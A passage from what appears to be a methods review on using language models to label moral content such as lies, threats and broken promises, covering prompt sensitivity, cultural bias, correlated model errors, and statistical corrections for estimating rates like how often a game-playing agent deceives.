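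Some independent evidence suggests that models give relationships less weight than people do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gave people and models ambiguous dilemmas with different kinds of added context. Details about relationships shifted people's choices most, while most models responded more to explicit statements about consequences. Only 20 people took part. The study also measured choices, so it doesn't show which moral ground a model would report.

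Claude and Gemini had almost the same score on verdicts, but Gemini's choice of grounds was substantially further from the annotators' than Claude's was. Verdict scores are therefore a poor guide for choosing a model to label grounds.

### How far the result reaches

The five annotators share a broadly Central European background. Annotators from elsewhere might put more weight on respect or less on promises, and the models' judgments might then look closer to people's or further from them. A more varied group would probably also agree less among themselves, which would lower the human agreement figure of 0.42 that the models fall short of.

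Machidon and colleagues also chose the items by hand, which was sensible for a study of moral grounds. But this means the overlaps don't represent ETHICS as a whole, let alone long scenes from a novel or game. They also acknowledge that their selection may reflect their own view of what counts as moral.

The models answered under a single prompting protocol. Much of the difference in the toll booth case might disappear if the prompt also told them to choose "irrelevant" whenever the excuse has no bearing on the duty, even if it reveals another wrong. The human annotators came closer to this reading without that instruction, so the difference is real, but it could be easy to correct.

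A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. The answer format listed the verdict before the moral ground, so a model that filled in the fields in order, without reasoning first, chose its verdict before it named a principle. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such explanations may be rationalisations fitted to the verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers some evidence of this, having classified explanations from 13 models by stage of moral development. On this scale, most adults reason in terms of social rules and duties, but the models nearly always appealed to the more abstract principles of the highest stages. Some did so even when the action they had chosen fitted a lower stage.

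People rationalise too, so the moral grounds they tick, like those the models tick, are not a record of how they reached their verdicts. Machidon and colleagues claim only to compare the grounds that each side expressed.

This problem is less serious for labelling. If a researcher wants to know whether a scene contains a lie, the label "dishonesty" is correct when someone lies, however the model arrived at it. The problem matters more when the researcher takes correct grounds on a test set as proof that the model's verdicts depend on them, and so expects good verdicts on new scenes. Changing one feature at a time, as in the example of the convicted prisoners, is a better test of whether the verdicts depend on those grounds.

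### What other comparisons found

Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, tested whether models could infer a person's moral grounds from their decision. People in six language groups chose between two actions in a dilemma and rated how well four ethical principles fitted their choice. Models then saw the dilemma and the chosen action, and had to predict which principle the person had rated highest. They did significantly better than chance only when the prompt included examples of the same person's earlier answers. This supports the view that a decision reveals little about the moral grounds for it. However, the models had at most eight billion parameters, and another person might also find it hard to guess an individual's reason.

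*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral grounds chosen by models and human annotators for 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were asked to decide whether a tweet was hate speech, name the moral category and mark the words that justified it. Their F1 scores for hate speech ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. Their scores for the moral category exceeded 0.35 in only 5 of 24 combinations of model, language and prompt, even though a model got credit for matching any one of up to three human labels.

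The contrast in scores exaggerates the difference, because a guess between two answers is right far more often than a guess among ten categories. The reference annotations also came from a single annotator, except in Portuguese. In the Portuguese tweets, which allow a better comparison, the words that two annotators marked overlapped by 0.55 to 0.63 after they had discussed their disagreements. The overlap between models and people was 0.10 to 0.34. Models tended to mark longer passages, which lowers the overlap even when those passages include the right words.

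*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) extracted the values that people and models mentioned when explaining their verdicts on 1,618 Reddit dilemmas. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Respect took a larger share of the models' mentions than of people's, as it did in the Slovenian study. Honesty did too, though in the Slovenian study its share was smaller for models. Russo and colleagues compared overall distributions and didn't match explanations that supported the same verdict. Some of the models' narrowness is also to be expected, because the study compared ten models with thousands of commenters.

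Models can also give different verdicts on similar moral grounds. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, found that models' verdicts on the same dilemmas changed with the language of the prompt. Yet appeals to overall welfare dominated their best model's explanations in five of the six languages.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that models asked by Zhu and Lazar to list moral considerations mentioned deception more often than the philosophers did. On 100 dilemmas, totaled across 11 models, 185 points about deception or manipulation appeared only in a model's list and 23 only in the philosophers'. The counts for effects on relationships or trust were closer, with 57 points only in the models' lists and 75 only in the philosophers'. Models did much of the sorting behind these counts, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but they make it unlikely that current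 models overlook dishonesty as a kind of wrong.

The two results are compatible if models usually detect the lie or the broken promise but often leave it out when asked what makes the act wrong. In that case, a researcher who needs those features should use a prompt with a separate yes-or-no field for each one ("Does anyone break a promise?") instead of asking for the ground of a verdict. The model then doesn't have to choose between reporting the broken promise and reporting disrespect. Researchers would still need to check the answers against scenes known to contain a broken promise.

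## Errors from wording, missing context, language and culture

With separate yes-or-no questions, a model can label a scenario as both a broken promise and disrespect instead of choosing one. Its answers can still change with the wording of the question or scenario, the scenarios it has already read, and the language used. Models also tend to rate some kinds of wrongdoing as less serious than people do, and several models can make the same mistake. People make some of these errors too, though not always in the same direction.

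### How the question is worded

A labeller who answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?" *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested this with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on twenty established dilemmas about subjects such as assisted dying. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not reason first and "yes" was printed before "no", it almost always answered "no" to both questions. Most of the effect came from a preference for the word "no", and the rest from a preference for the option printed last.

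Reversing the question and the order of the options exposes a preference like this, but it can miss others. GPT-5.6 Luna, also run without reasoning, would have passed that check. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the model favoured whichever letter stood for the affirmative answer, with a pull of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A model with this bias could report too many lies and threats whatever labels the researcher uses. The effect is probably weaker for a plain question about whether a character lied than for a dilemma on which the model has no firm leaning.

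Huang cites earlier research in which models contradicted themselves in this way far more than people did, though Huang did not set out to compare the two. One remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record it. When two models from different families did the recording, they agreed on 99.3% of the statements they both scored.

The layout of the prompt also affects models' moral judgments. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, four models judged who was at fault in Reddit dilemmas. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions, changed 22.5%. Repeating an identical prompt changed only about 8%. Researchers who compare labels from two periods should therefore keep the whole prompt fixed, including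 parts that seem irrelevant to the answer.

### Emotional wording and rewording

Models learn from text in which people use angry or disgusted language to describe acts they condemn, so an emotion word can affect a model's judgment even when the act stays the same. Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman showed in 2022 that rewording a scenario could reverse a language model's moral verdicts.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested the effect of emotion words on newer models. It used 4,678 one-line situations from Reddit on which people's opinions differ, such as buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter. GPT-5.1 wrote two extra versions of each, one with a positive emotion ("Feeling joy, I am buying...") and one with a negative one. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was from 1 to 7, and four people did the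 same for 100 of the situations. The table shows the average change in rating from the original version.

| Labeller | Positive emotion added | Negative emotion added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
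| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions raise models' ratings and negative emotions lower them, while people show no such regular shift. The conclusion fits the small models best. Ratings shifted in both expected directions for only four of the seven models, and hardly shifted for the two strongest. People's average shifts were about as large as GPT-5.1's, although negative emotions slightly raised their ratings. The four people differed from one another, as the models did, and adding a negative emotion lowered one person's average rating by 0.26 but raised another's by 0.85. With only four people and 100 situations, we can't tell whether a larger group would show a regular pattern.

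Some of the shifts may not be errors. One sentence pattern began with "Out of", as in "out of compassion", which gives the person a motive, and motives can matter morally. Remorse raised the models' ratings, and many people would also be less harsh toward someone who regrets an act.

The results of a second test, on the justice part of the ETHICS dataset, are harder to dismiss. The items come in sets of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable, and Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four. Llama 3.1 8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 11% of the sets with a positive emotion and 20% of those with a negative one. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 4% and 3%.

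Emotional wording also affects people's judgments. In the survey for *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, 132 people answered 20 dilemmas in different versions. Vivid descriptions of suffering made them about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke a moral rule but relieved the suffering. Most of the shifts among the 22 models in that study were between 5 and 15 points. Researchers therefore have little reason to expect a big increase in this kind of error if they replace human annotators with a current large model, but they do if they use a small one.

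In the Reddit study, changing the narrator's point of view altered more verdicts than small edits did. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered 7.5% of verdicts, no more than repeating the same prompt would. Retelling the post in the third person altered 27.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and found that all preserved the central conflict. But the retellings also dropped the forum's own vocabulary and its usual closing question, so the change of perspective may not explain the whole effect. It is also unclear how often people would change their verdicts after reading the same retellings. To be safe, researchers should label scenes in their original form instead of shortening or retelling them.

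### When the evidence is in an earlier scene

Here are two invented scenes from the same story:

> **Scene 1.** Mara tells her brother Tom that she has sold their mother's ring. He says he'll keep quiet if she keeps quiet about his debts. "People fall down those cellar steps all the time," he adds. As he leaves, she tells him he can take her car on Saturday.

> **Scene 2.** On Saturday their mother asks where her ring is. "At the jeweller's, being cleaned," says Mara. Tom walks in, takes the car keys out of Mara's coat and heads for the door. "Mind the cellar steps," he tells her.

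A labeller who sees only the second scene would probably report only that Tom took a car without permission. The first scene shows that Mara lied, that Tom threatened her, and that he had permission to take the car. The missing scene therefore causes two false negatives and one false positive.

A person who saw only the second scene would make the same mistakes. But annotators who read a story in order remember the earlier scenes, while a model that receives each scene in a separate query has no access to them. Separate queries make sense for tweets, as in Skorski and Landowska's study, but not for scenes that depend on one another.

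The researcher can include the earlier scenes in the prompt, or a running list of what each character knows, has promised and has agreed to. If a model writes that list, it may leave out the remark about the cellar steps because the remark seemed unimportant at the time. In a branching game, a player may also reach the second scene by a route on which Mara never sold the ring. Her answer is then true, so the researcher has to label the scene together with the route that led to it.

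The main comparisons with annotators don't show how often models make these errors, because most of the texts stand alone and the scores combine ironic texts with plain ones, and stated harm with implied harm. The closest evidence concerns unreliable narrators. In *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) had ten people with degrees in English literature label 817 first-person texts, including excerpts from fiction, blog posts and Reddit posts. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to classify unreliable narrators automatically.

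The annotators looked for three signs of unreliability. The table compares how well two annotators agreed, before discussing their differences, with the best result from any of six models, including versions trained on the task. Kappa and F1 are different measures, so the last column gives the highest macro F1 expected from random guessing.

| Sign of unreliability | Two annotators (kappa) | Best model (macro F1) | Random guessing |
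|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator's own hedging, digressions or gaps in memory | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| A contradiction by another character, or an unreliable younger self | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| A familiar type, such as a naive observer or a rogue | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The models did reasonably well when the sign was in the narrator's choice of words, but little better than guessing when they had to compare the narrator's account with someone else's. Trained readers agreed about equally well on all three signs, so the comparison was not unusually hard for people. If a model has the same weakness when it labels moral content, it may accept a narrator's claim that another man started a fight, even though a witness in the same scene contradicts it.

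That last step is an inference, because these were not moral labels. Brei and colleagues also excluded narrators who lie on purpose. Their longest text had about 1,050 tokens, which is well under a thousand words. The models included GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, and newer ones may do much better. The present evidence doesn't show whether a model can follow a deception across the chapters of a novel.

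### Severity that depends on the kind of wrong

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 one-sentence vignettes, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Psychologists had written each vignette to represent one moral foundation, and had already collected ratings from a nationally representative sample of US adults.

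On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. They differed most from people on loyalty violations, such as a vignette in which an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The models still ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order as people did.

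A slant of this kind distorts severity labels more than scoring everything too high does, because it can reverse the order of two wrongs. Suppose people rate a cruel joke at 2.4 and a betrayal at 2.6. A model that adds 0.3 to violations of care and subtracts 0.5 from violations of loyalty gives them 2.7 and 2.1. If a researcher counts scores of 2.5 or more as serious, the model's scores would put the joke in that group and leave the betrayal out. The slant does not affect comparisons between two betrayals.

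Researchers can estimate the slant by having people rate a sample of scenes for each foundation and averaging the difference between the model's scores and theirs. They can then subtract that average from the model's scores. This works only if the difference is about the same for mild and grave cases. It also requires knowing which foundation a scene involves, and models often disagree with annotators about that.

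Whether the slant is an error depends on whose judgment the label should represent. Kirgis cites research in which American liberals gave more weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weighted the foundations more evenly. The models' ratings lean liberal, so many individual Americans would agree with them even though the ratings differ from the national average. Human annotators can have the same slant. Most of the people who labelled the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus were liberals who scored far higher on care than on purity.

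Nearly every company's larger, more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller ones. The problem may have grown, but some of the difference may reflect changes in what Americans think, because the human ratings are about ten years older than the newest models in the study, which date from early 2025.

### Language and culture

A model may label a translated scenario differently because it was trained on less text in that language, because a translated word has different moral overtones, or because it applies the norms of one culture to a story from another. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that models' choices about whom a self-driving car should spare varied with the language of the prompt and sometimes differed sharply from people's. Later research by Farid's group found that models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas also changed with the language.

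Trager and colleagues provide evidence on moral category labels, though their data are tweets. The table shows their F1 scores, averaged over two models and three prompts.

| Language | Hate speech | Moral category | Source of the tweets | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.68 | 0.27 | Collections of offensive or hateful tweets | 1 |
| Italian | 0.79 | 0.38 | Politics and immigration | 1 |
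| Persian | 0.68 | 0.28 | A general hate-speech collection | 1 |
| Portuguese | 0.68 | 0.28 | A Brazilian minister's resignation | 2 |

Language alone can't explain the differences in scores. Trager's group attributes the lower scores in Persian and Portuguese to models' difficulty with underrepresented languages, but on average the models did no better in English, the best-represented language. Italian may have scored higher because its tweets were easier, or because the Italian annotator happened to label more like the models. The study used different tweets and different annotators for each language, so it can't separate these causes. A better test would translate the same scenarios into each language and have several native speakers label every version.

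The annotators were five graduate students with an average age of 29. They leaned liberal and came from households with above-average incomes for their countries. The two who labelled the Portuguese tweets came from different regions of Brazil and different racial groups, but each of the other three languages had only one annotator, whose labels were the sole standard for correct answers. If that student overlooked an insult to religion, the scoring would count a model as correct for missing it and record a false positive if the model flagged it.

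Adding annotators from the same background doesn't correct a cultural bias in the labels. Suppose a teenager in a story contradicts his grandfather in front of guests. Suppose also that 60% of readers in the country where the story is set would call this disrespectful, but only 20% of graduate students would. A majority of five randomly chosen readers would label it disrespectful about 68% of the time. A majority of five students would do so only 6% of the time, and even less often with more students. The students would mostly agree with each other, so the usual quality check, agreement between annotators, would not reveal the bias. Compared with the students' labels, a model that answered as they do would seem accurate, and one that answered as most readers in the country do would seem wrong.

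Even within a single language, the choice of annotators can affect how accurate a model appears. Becker and colleagues gave 150 German passages to experts on their project, to students and to models, all with the same detailed instructions. The models' labels matched the students' better than the experts', so the models would score higher against the students' labels, even though the experts knew the definition best.

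There is less evidence on full scenarios in other languages. In the 2026 study by Li, Kang and De Bie, the models' leniency was greater on the Chinese dilemmas than on the English Reddit posts. The stories and the people also differed, so language may not be the cause. Machidon and colleagues included models adapted for Slovene but used only English items, and they warn against reading their results as a comparison of cultures.

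### When several models make the same mistake

A majority vote among models corrects errors only when the models make different ones. If nine models each miss 20% of the lies in a set of stories, and their errors are independent, the majority will miss only about 2%. But if half of each model's misses are lies described so flatly that every model overlooks them, the majority will miss about 10%, and adding more models won't help.

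Researchers can express this as an effective number of voters. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, using items that each already had labels from 100 people. On one set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models would be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones.

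The majority was right on 72.0% of those items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Picking the best model after seeing the scores favours it somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points. Statistical methods such as the Dawid-Skene model recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Unanimous answers were wrong about 9% of the time.

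People also share mistakes, though less often than the models do. Kohli puts the effective number for people at 4.0 to 5.8. Some of the models' shared errors may be defensible answers, since the reference was a majority vote and the 100 people disagreed on many of the items.

Other researchers have found similar correlations on different tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Errors were more correlated between more accurate models, so replacing weak models with strong ones may make errors less independent.

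The evidence is less direct for moral labelling, which none of these tasks involved. The models labelled 59% of the German passages as moralising, against a reference figure of 49%, which suggests that they tended to err in the same direction. In that study, a majority vote of five models also never beat the best single model. In the Slovenian comparison, frontier models chose more similar moral principles than people did. But on the ambiguous conflicts in the Reddit study, pairs of the four models gave the same verdict only 63% to 77% of the time.

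Agreement figures don't show how many errors models share, since two models also agree when both are right. A researcher can measure the overlap directly by having careful annotators label a random sample of scenes, marking where each model is wrong, and checking how often the errors coincide. If most do, the money for a third model would be better spent on human annotators. Scenes on which the models disagree are worth checking by hand, but the researcher should also check some on which they agree, because a vote among the models can't reveal a lie that all of them missed.

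## What labelling errors do to the results

Researchers usually use moral labels to calculate a rate, such as the share of scenes in which an AI agent deceives someone, and then compare the rates of several agents. When a type of wrongdoing is rare, labels from even a fairly accurate model can give a rate that is far from the true one.

### From label errors to a wrong rate

A model marks a scene as deceptive either because it has caught a real deception or because it has raised a false alarm. The share of scenes it marks is therefore:

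observed rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The three main models in the comparison by Skorski and Landowska had an average false negative rate of 19.4% (a recall of 80.6%) and an average false positive rate of 16.1%. If an agent deceives in 5% of scenes, a model with these error rates would label 19.3% of scenes as deceptive (0.05 × 0.806 + 0.95 × 0.161 = 0.1933). If the agent deceives in 10% of scenes, the model would label 22.6% as deceptive (0.10 × 0.806 + 0.90 × 0.161 = 0.2255).

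Suppose the second agent chooses at random. MACHIAVELLI sets the random agent's score at 100. The first agent deceives half as often, so it should score 50, but with the labelling errors it scores 86. It actually deceives in only about a fifth of the scenes where it is labelled as deceptive. The table applies the same error rates to other agents.

| True rate of deception | Observed rate | Correct score | Observed score | Marked scenes that are real |
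|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.1% | 0 | 71 | 0% |
| 5% | 19.3% | 50 | 86 | 21% |
| 10% (random agent) | 22.6% | 100 | 100 | 36% |
| 20% | 29.0% | 200 | 129 | 56% |
| 50% | 48.4% | 500 | 214 | 83% |

An agent that never deceives anyone would still score 71, so a reader who saw scores between 71 and 100 might conclude that the agents hardly differ from random play, even though some are perfectly honest.

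The error rates in this example are for labelling moral foundations, not deception, in tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. The example shows what could happen to a benchmark, but it is not evidence that this happened in MACHIAVELLI or anywhere else.

False positives cause most of the error in the score. If the model caught every wrong but kept its false positive rate of 16.1%, the first agent would still score 83, when the correct score is 50. If the model missed as many wrongs as it does now but had a false positive rate of 1%, the agent would score 56. A model that misses fewer wrongs than a trained annotator but produces more false positives is therefore a poor substitute for the annotator when counting rare wrongs.

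If the error rates are the same for every agent, the errors don't change the expected ranking, but they do shrink the differences between agents. The real gap of 5 percentage points becomes 3.2, and the false alarms add noise. With perfect labels, a study would need about 430 scenes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. With the model's labels, it would need about 2,500.

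### Recovering the true rate

A researcher who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the base rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the first agent, this gives (0.1933 − 0.161) / (0.806 − 0.161) = 0.0323 / 0.645 = 0.05. For the second, it gives 0.0645 / 0.645 = 0.10. The corrected score is 50, which is the right value.

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for studies in which one language model grades another's answers. The denominator, recall minus the false positive rate, is Youden's *J*. It equals 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

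### Where the correction fails

The formula needs the error rates for the kind of text being counted, and these can differ a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly reported care in 15.2% of the Reddit comments without it, but in 35.8% of the tweets without it. Suppose 5% of a set of tweets expressed care. Claude would mark 38.7% of them, and a researcher who applied the Reddit error rates would get a corrected figure of 29.5%. If 5% of a set of Reddit comments expressed care, applying the Twitter error rates would give about −29%. The researcher would know that a negative rate was wrong, but could easily accept 29.5%.

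Error rates that differ between agents are a more serious problem, because they can reverse a ranking. In a game with labels written in advance, two agents that reach the same scene get the same label, right or wrong, but agents that visit different scenes can have different error rates. For example, one agent may spend its time in a royal court full of whispered plans, where the model wrongly labels 22% of honest scenes as deceptive. If that agent deceives in 5% of scenes, its observed rate is 24.9%, and it scores 111 against the random agent's 100. Correcting with the shared error rates makes this worse, because the correction divides the mistake by *J*. The corrected rate is 13.7% and the score is 137, even though the agent deceives half as often as the random one.

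*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar case, in which two models answered exam questions and a third model marked the answers. On biology questions, one marker had a *J* of 0.38 for the first model's answers and 0.09 for the second's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one model's answers could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. At a *J* of 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate can move the corrected score by up to about ten points.

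An automatic scorer can be accurate overall and still distort a comparison between prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, varied the follow-up prompt, and used an automatic scorer to mark unsupported claims in the answers. The scorer's F1 over all prompts was 0.92, but its false positive rate ranged from 3% under one prompt to 33% under another. In the scorer's labels, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points higher under one prompt than under a neutral one. In the reference labels, which came from another language model, the difference was 2.3 points, which could be chance. The exact range of false positive rates is uncertain, because the reference labels were themselves a model's and the test of error rates had only 48 answers per prompt. The fall from 9.3 to 2.3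 points is better supported, because Crayton compared both sets of labels on the same 300 combinations of question and model.

Too few human labels also make the correction useless. When Crayton used error rates from those 48 answers per prompt to correct another difference, the result was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. In the deception example, 100 randomly chosen scenes would contain about 95 without deception, and the false positive rate estimated from them could easily be 9% or 23% instead of 16%. That uncertainty alone would give the corrected 5% a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction.

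A published interval should include the uncertainty in the labelling error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items in different peer reviews were similar, estimated the error rates from 164 checked pairs, and varied those rates along with the data in each of 10,000 bootstrap draws. It also states that the error rates might not apply to pairs of human reviews, which the checked set did not include.

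### Combining model labels with a human sample

In newer methods, people label a random sample of the scenes being studied, and the researcher uses those labels to measure how much the model's errors change the result. The researcher then doesn't have to assume that error rates measured on other scenes also apply to these.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the simplest version. For a rate, the estimate is:

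estimate = (model's rate on all the other scenes) − (model's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose the model marks 19.3% of a large collection. People read 500 random scenes and mark 25 as deceptive, while the model marks 97 of the same 500. The model's rate on the sample is 14.4 points too high, so the estimate is 19.3% − 14.4% = 4.9%. The 95% confidence interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(*s*²₁ / *n* + *s*²₂ / *N*)

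Here *n* is the number of scenes that people labelled and *N* is the number that only the model labelled. *s*²₁ is the variance of the difference between the model's label and the people's label on the same scene, and *s*²₂ is the variance of the model's labels. Since *N* is usually large, the width depends mostly on how often the model and the people disagree. The method makes no assumption about why they disagree.

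Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on scientific data for which they knew the right answer. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with their method and 449 without the model's predictions. A test for deforestation in the Amazon needed 21 labels instead of 35. The reduction was smaller for a question about health insurance, from 6,653 labels to 5,569. In every application, treating the predictions as correct produced a confidence interval that missed the true value.

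These savings depend on a good model, and for rare wrongs the basic version can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A later version multiplies the model's labels by a weight, λ, in both places where they enter the estimate. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. The next table gives the approximate margin of error around a true rate of 5% when people label 500 random scenes and a model labels a very large number.

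| Method | Model from the example | Better model (misses 10%, false alarms 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 human labels alone | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the 500 | ±5.0 points | ±1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±3.3 points | ±1.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±1.8 points | ±1.0 points |

With the error rates from the example, two of the three methods are worse than discarding the model's labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimator does worst because it uses the human sample only to estimate error rates, not to estimate the rate of deception directly. Even with the best λ, the model adds only about as much information as 70 more human labels would. The better model helps much more, making 500 human labels as informative as about 1,850.

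Using the model's probabilities instead of only its chosen labels can also help. A scene with a 51% probability of deception then counts differently from one with 99%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this can noticeably affect how efficient such estimates are.

Many studies want to explain a label as well as count it, for instance by testing whether agents deceive more often when they are losing. Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replaces each label with a corrected value that a researcher can use in an ordinary regression:

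*Ỹ* = *g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

*g* is a separate program's prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and other information about the text. *R* is 1 if a person labelled the scene and 0 if not, *Y* is that person's label, and *π* is the probability that the researcher selects the scene for human labelling.

Suppose an honest scene, whose true value is 0, has a predicted value of 0.2 and a 5% chance of being selected for checking. If nobody checks it, its corrected value is 0.2. If someone does, the corrected value is 0.2 + 20 × (0 − 0.2) = −3.8. That number is meaningless for a single scene, but over many such scenes the average is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (−3.8) = 0, the true value. The averages are correct even when the model is badly biased, provided that the researcher knows the chance of selection, *π*, for every scene and it is never zero.

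Egami and colleagues tested this correction on existing datasets, using 100 human labels for each. On misinformation, the language model was right 78% of the time. Counting its labels directly gave a rate that was off by 9 percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true rate less than 1% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it 96% of the time. The typical error was 5.0 points using the human labels alone and 4.3 using the correction. On toxic language, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the correction reduced the error only from 5.0 to 4.9. The method still gives valid results when the model is poor, but it saves almost no human work.

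Software exists for both methods. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists packages in Python and R, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with a package that helps plan the size of the human-labelled sample.

### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often label errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as detecting hate speech or political ideology, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in group A than in group B", once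 with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

Conclusions drawn from model labels differed from those drawn from human labels in about 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they showed none. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and a difference in the opposite direction in 4%.

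A dishonest researcher could easily produce a false finding by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. When the choice was limited to the seven best models, the share was still 70%.

A high F1 score, high agreement among human annotators and passing the alternative annotator test were all weak predictors of a correct conclusion. One task had an F1 of 0.93, but its conclusions were wrong half the time. Wrong conclusions were most common when the result was close to the significance threshold, where the error rate reached about 70%.

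Some of these disagreements would also occur between two groups of people. A result just below the threshold with one set of human labels could easily fall just above it with another, and Baumann's group counts such a switch as an error by the model. The group reports that its estimates changed little when it allowed for this uncertainty. None of the tasks involved labelling moral foundations, and stronger models have come out since. But the group had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and annotators often disagree about moral labels.

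Baumann's group also tested remedies. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left false findings in 30% to 38% of cases. Using 100 human labels alone cut this to about 10%. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning also reduced false findings, but they missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mix, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average.

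That seems to contradict the studies that recommend combining the two kinds of labels, but the deception example suggests a partial explanation. Labels from a model with many false alarms add little to a human sample, and a correction that gives them too much weight makes the estimate less precise. Before paying for 100,000 model labels, a researcher should label a few hundred texts by hand to estimate how much the model would add.

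### How to check the labels

Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 scenes for each of the two agents in the example. A check of the results could work as follows:

1. Fix the model, the prompt and the comparison to be reported before anyone looks at the results. Use separate scenes for improving the prompt.
2. List the scenes as each agent met them, so that a scene visited 40 times counts 40 times. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient sample mislead if the model errs more on content that counts more.
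3. For each agent, draw 500 scenes at random from those the model marked and 500 from those it did not.
4. Have at least three people read each scene without seeing the model's label. Give them the same question and the same earlier scenes that the model had.
5. Calculate each agent's rate as (share marked × share of marked scenes that people confirm) + (share unmarked × share of unmarked scenes in which people find a deception).

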